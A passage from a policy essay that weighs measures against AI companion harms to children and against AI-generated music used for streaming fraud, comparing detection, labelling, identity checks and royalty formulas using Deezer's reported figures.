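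Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companions for minors are really recalls, because a company could return with a safer product. Calling them recalls may reduce political resistance, but children would still lose the benefits of companions in the meantime. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) points to advice, practice at social skills and support at any hour. Bernstein cites a study of students in which 3% said that the companion app Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, but a fair estimate of a ban's harms has to include the loss of such benefits.

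Lawsuits are slower, but they can be brought against a company whatever its product is called. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first trial over addiction to social media. Bernstein takes the verdict as a sign that courts will treat harmful design as a product defect. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children and deception of adults. A verdict may come years after a child was hurt, so liability protects children mainly by making other companies more careful.

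Loneliness is the most distant cause on the list. Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 in 2024, according to figures Bernstein cites. Chatbots can't have started that decline, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, but they may now be adding to it. SickKids' *AI chatbots and companions*, from a Canadian children's hospital, describes young people turning to chatbots because they are lonely, and Bernstein cites research linking heavy, long-term use to greater loneliness. Together, these effects would form a reinforcing loop. A city could weaken it by funding youth clubs, and a chatbot company could do so by ending conversations after an hour.

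Bernstein's framework takes its name from public health, but it would regulate chatbots without addressing the other causes of loneliness. That is reasonable when a child is in immediate danger. Youth clubs could help lonely children who never use a chatbot, but they would not help the girls in Almendralejo. Neither Bernstein nor Jiao and colleagues estimate how many children each measure would protect, so the case for product design rests on how the harm happens rather than on measured results.

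### AI-generated music and fraudulent streams

Streaming fraud leaves better records, because the service that pays the royalties also counts the plays. A fraudster uploads songs, uses software to play them repeatedly, and collects the royalties. Many services pool a share of their income and divide it according to each track's share of all plays, so every fake play takes money from other musicians.

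Fraudsters faked plays before AI, but AI music generators make the fraud easier to hide. A million fake plays spread over ten songs give each song 100,000, which looks suspicious for an unknown artist. Spread over 10,000 songs, they give each only 100. Writing and recording that many songs used to be expensive, but generating them with AI costs very little.

Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks accounted for 1–3% of plays. Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of such tracks were fraudulent in 2025. If that proportion still held, fake plays of AI tracks would make up at most about 2.6% of all plays. These are Deezer's own figures, and they leave out any fraud it failed to detect.

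| Point of action | Sense of "upstream" | Who can act | How soon | How fraudsters could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on music models | Supply chain | Developers such as Suno and Udio | Months | Use another model |
| Identity checks on uploads | Supply chain | Distributors, which deliver tracks to services | Months | Use a less careful distributor |
| Detection and labelling | Time | Streaming services | In use at Deezer | Disguise the tracks |
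| Exclusion from recommendations | Causal distance | Streaming services | In use at Deezer | They have little need to |
| Refusing to pay for fake plays | None (it is the last step) | Streaming services | In use at Deezer | Imitate human listeners |
| A new royalty formula | Social level | Services and music companies | Probably years | Take over real listeners' accounts |

By responsibility, the most upstream point is the fraudster, whom the police may struggle to identify.

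The case for acting at the last step, the royalty calculation, is strongest if the aim is to stop fraudulent payments. Every fake play has to go through it before earning anything, and Deezer leaves out the plays it identifies as manipulated. This works whether a person or a model made the song. Excluding AI tracks from recommendations should do much less against fraud, because the fraudster's software is already set to play particular tracks. If 85 of every 100 plays are fake, recommendations can affect only the other 15.

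Labels don't affect that software either. Deezer began labelling AI music in June 2025. Deezer (2025) reported over 50,000 AI tracks uploaded a day that November, and Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms* reported nearly 75,000 the following June. Uploads might have grown even faster without labels, so the increase doesn't prove that labelling failed. A distributor can send the same track to many services, so a fraudster whom Deezer refuses to pay may still earn money elsewhere.

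Limits on music models have the same weakness as training a chatbot to refuse to write phishing emails, because a song made for a friend's wedding and one made for fraud can be identical. A developer could cap how many songs each account can make, which would slow down anyone who needs 10,000. But a fraudster could open more accounts or switch to another model.

### Labels and listeners

Labelling is easier to justify if the goal is for listeners to know what they are hearing. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, describes a blind test in which 97% of people failed to tell AI songs from human ones, and reports that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted labels on AI music. Three-quarters of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% had at least one such track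 in their playlists. The two groups differ and one track is a low threshold, but many listeners are probably mistaken.

A label is only as reliable as the information behind it. Spotify depends on music companies and distributors to disclose their use of AI, according to WinBuzzer's *Deezer Opens Free AI Music Detector for Playlists on Rival Platforms* (2026). Fraudsters have good reason not to disclose it. Deezer analyses the sound instead, and says it filters out 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). At 90,000 AI tracks a day, that would leave 90 undetected. The figure doesn't count human-made music mislabelled as AI. If Deezer also received 90,000 human-made tracks a day and mislabelled 0.1% of them, its recommendations would wrongly exclude 90 tracks a day.

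Such errors matter more as the penalties grow. In July 2026, Deezer began deleting AI tracks that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deletion keeps the catalogue smaller, but a fraudster could protect an unused track by playing it once every five months.

Fraudsters also reach real listeners. Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d’artistes* (2026) describes how they generate a song, pose as an existing band when they send it to a distributor, and get it placed on the band's page. Fans then play it, so a system that looks for fake plays may not detect the fraud. Distributors are best placed to prevent this by checking who is uploading. The two kinds of fraud therefore need different measures, and a service that stopped only fake plays might push more fraudsters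 towards impersonation.

### Changing how royalties are paid

A different royalty formula could make fake plays less profitable even when nobody detects them. Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay €10 a month, of which €7 goes to musicians. 999 subscribers play 500 tracks each, and the other is a fraudster who uses the account to play their own tracks 20,000 times. If the service divides the whole €7,000 by plays, the fraudster receives about €269. If it divides each subscriber's €7 only among the tracks that subscriber played, the fraudster gets back €7 of the €10 subscription and loses €3.

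This is a deeper change than a better detector because it alters a rule, and with it the reason to cheat. It would also move money from honest musicians whose fans play music all day to those whose fans listen to only a few albums. Fraudsters could respond by breaking into real subscribers' accounts, each of which would still yield up to €7. Deezer's figures can't show how much fraud the new formula would prevent. For now, there is stronger evidence for refusing to pay for fake plays, though the published figures don't show how much money that has saved.

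Neither measure would protect musicians from AI songs that people choose to play. Wendel cites a study by the authors' rights organisation CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy that estimated AI could put nearly 25% of creators' income at risk by 2028. Much of that risk could remain even if fraud disappeared. To reduce it, services and legislators would have to decide whether AI music should earn the same royalties as human music, and whether developers should pay the musicians whose songs they used for training.
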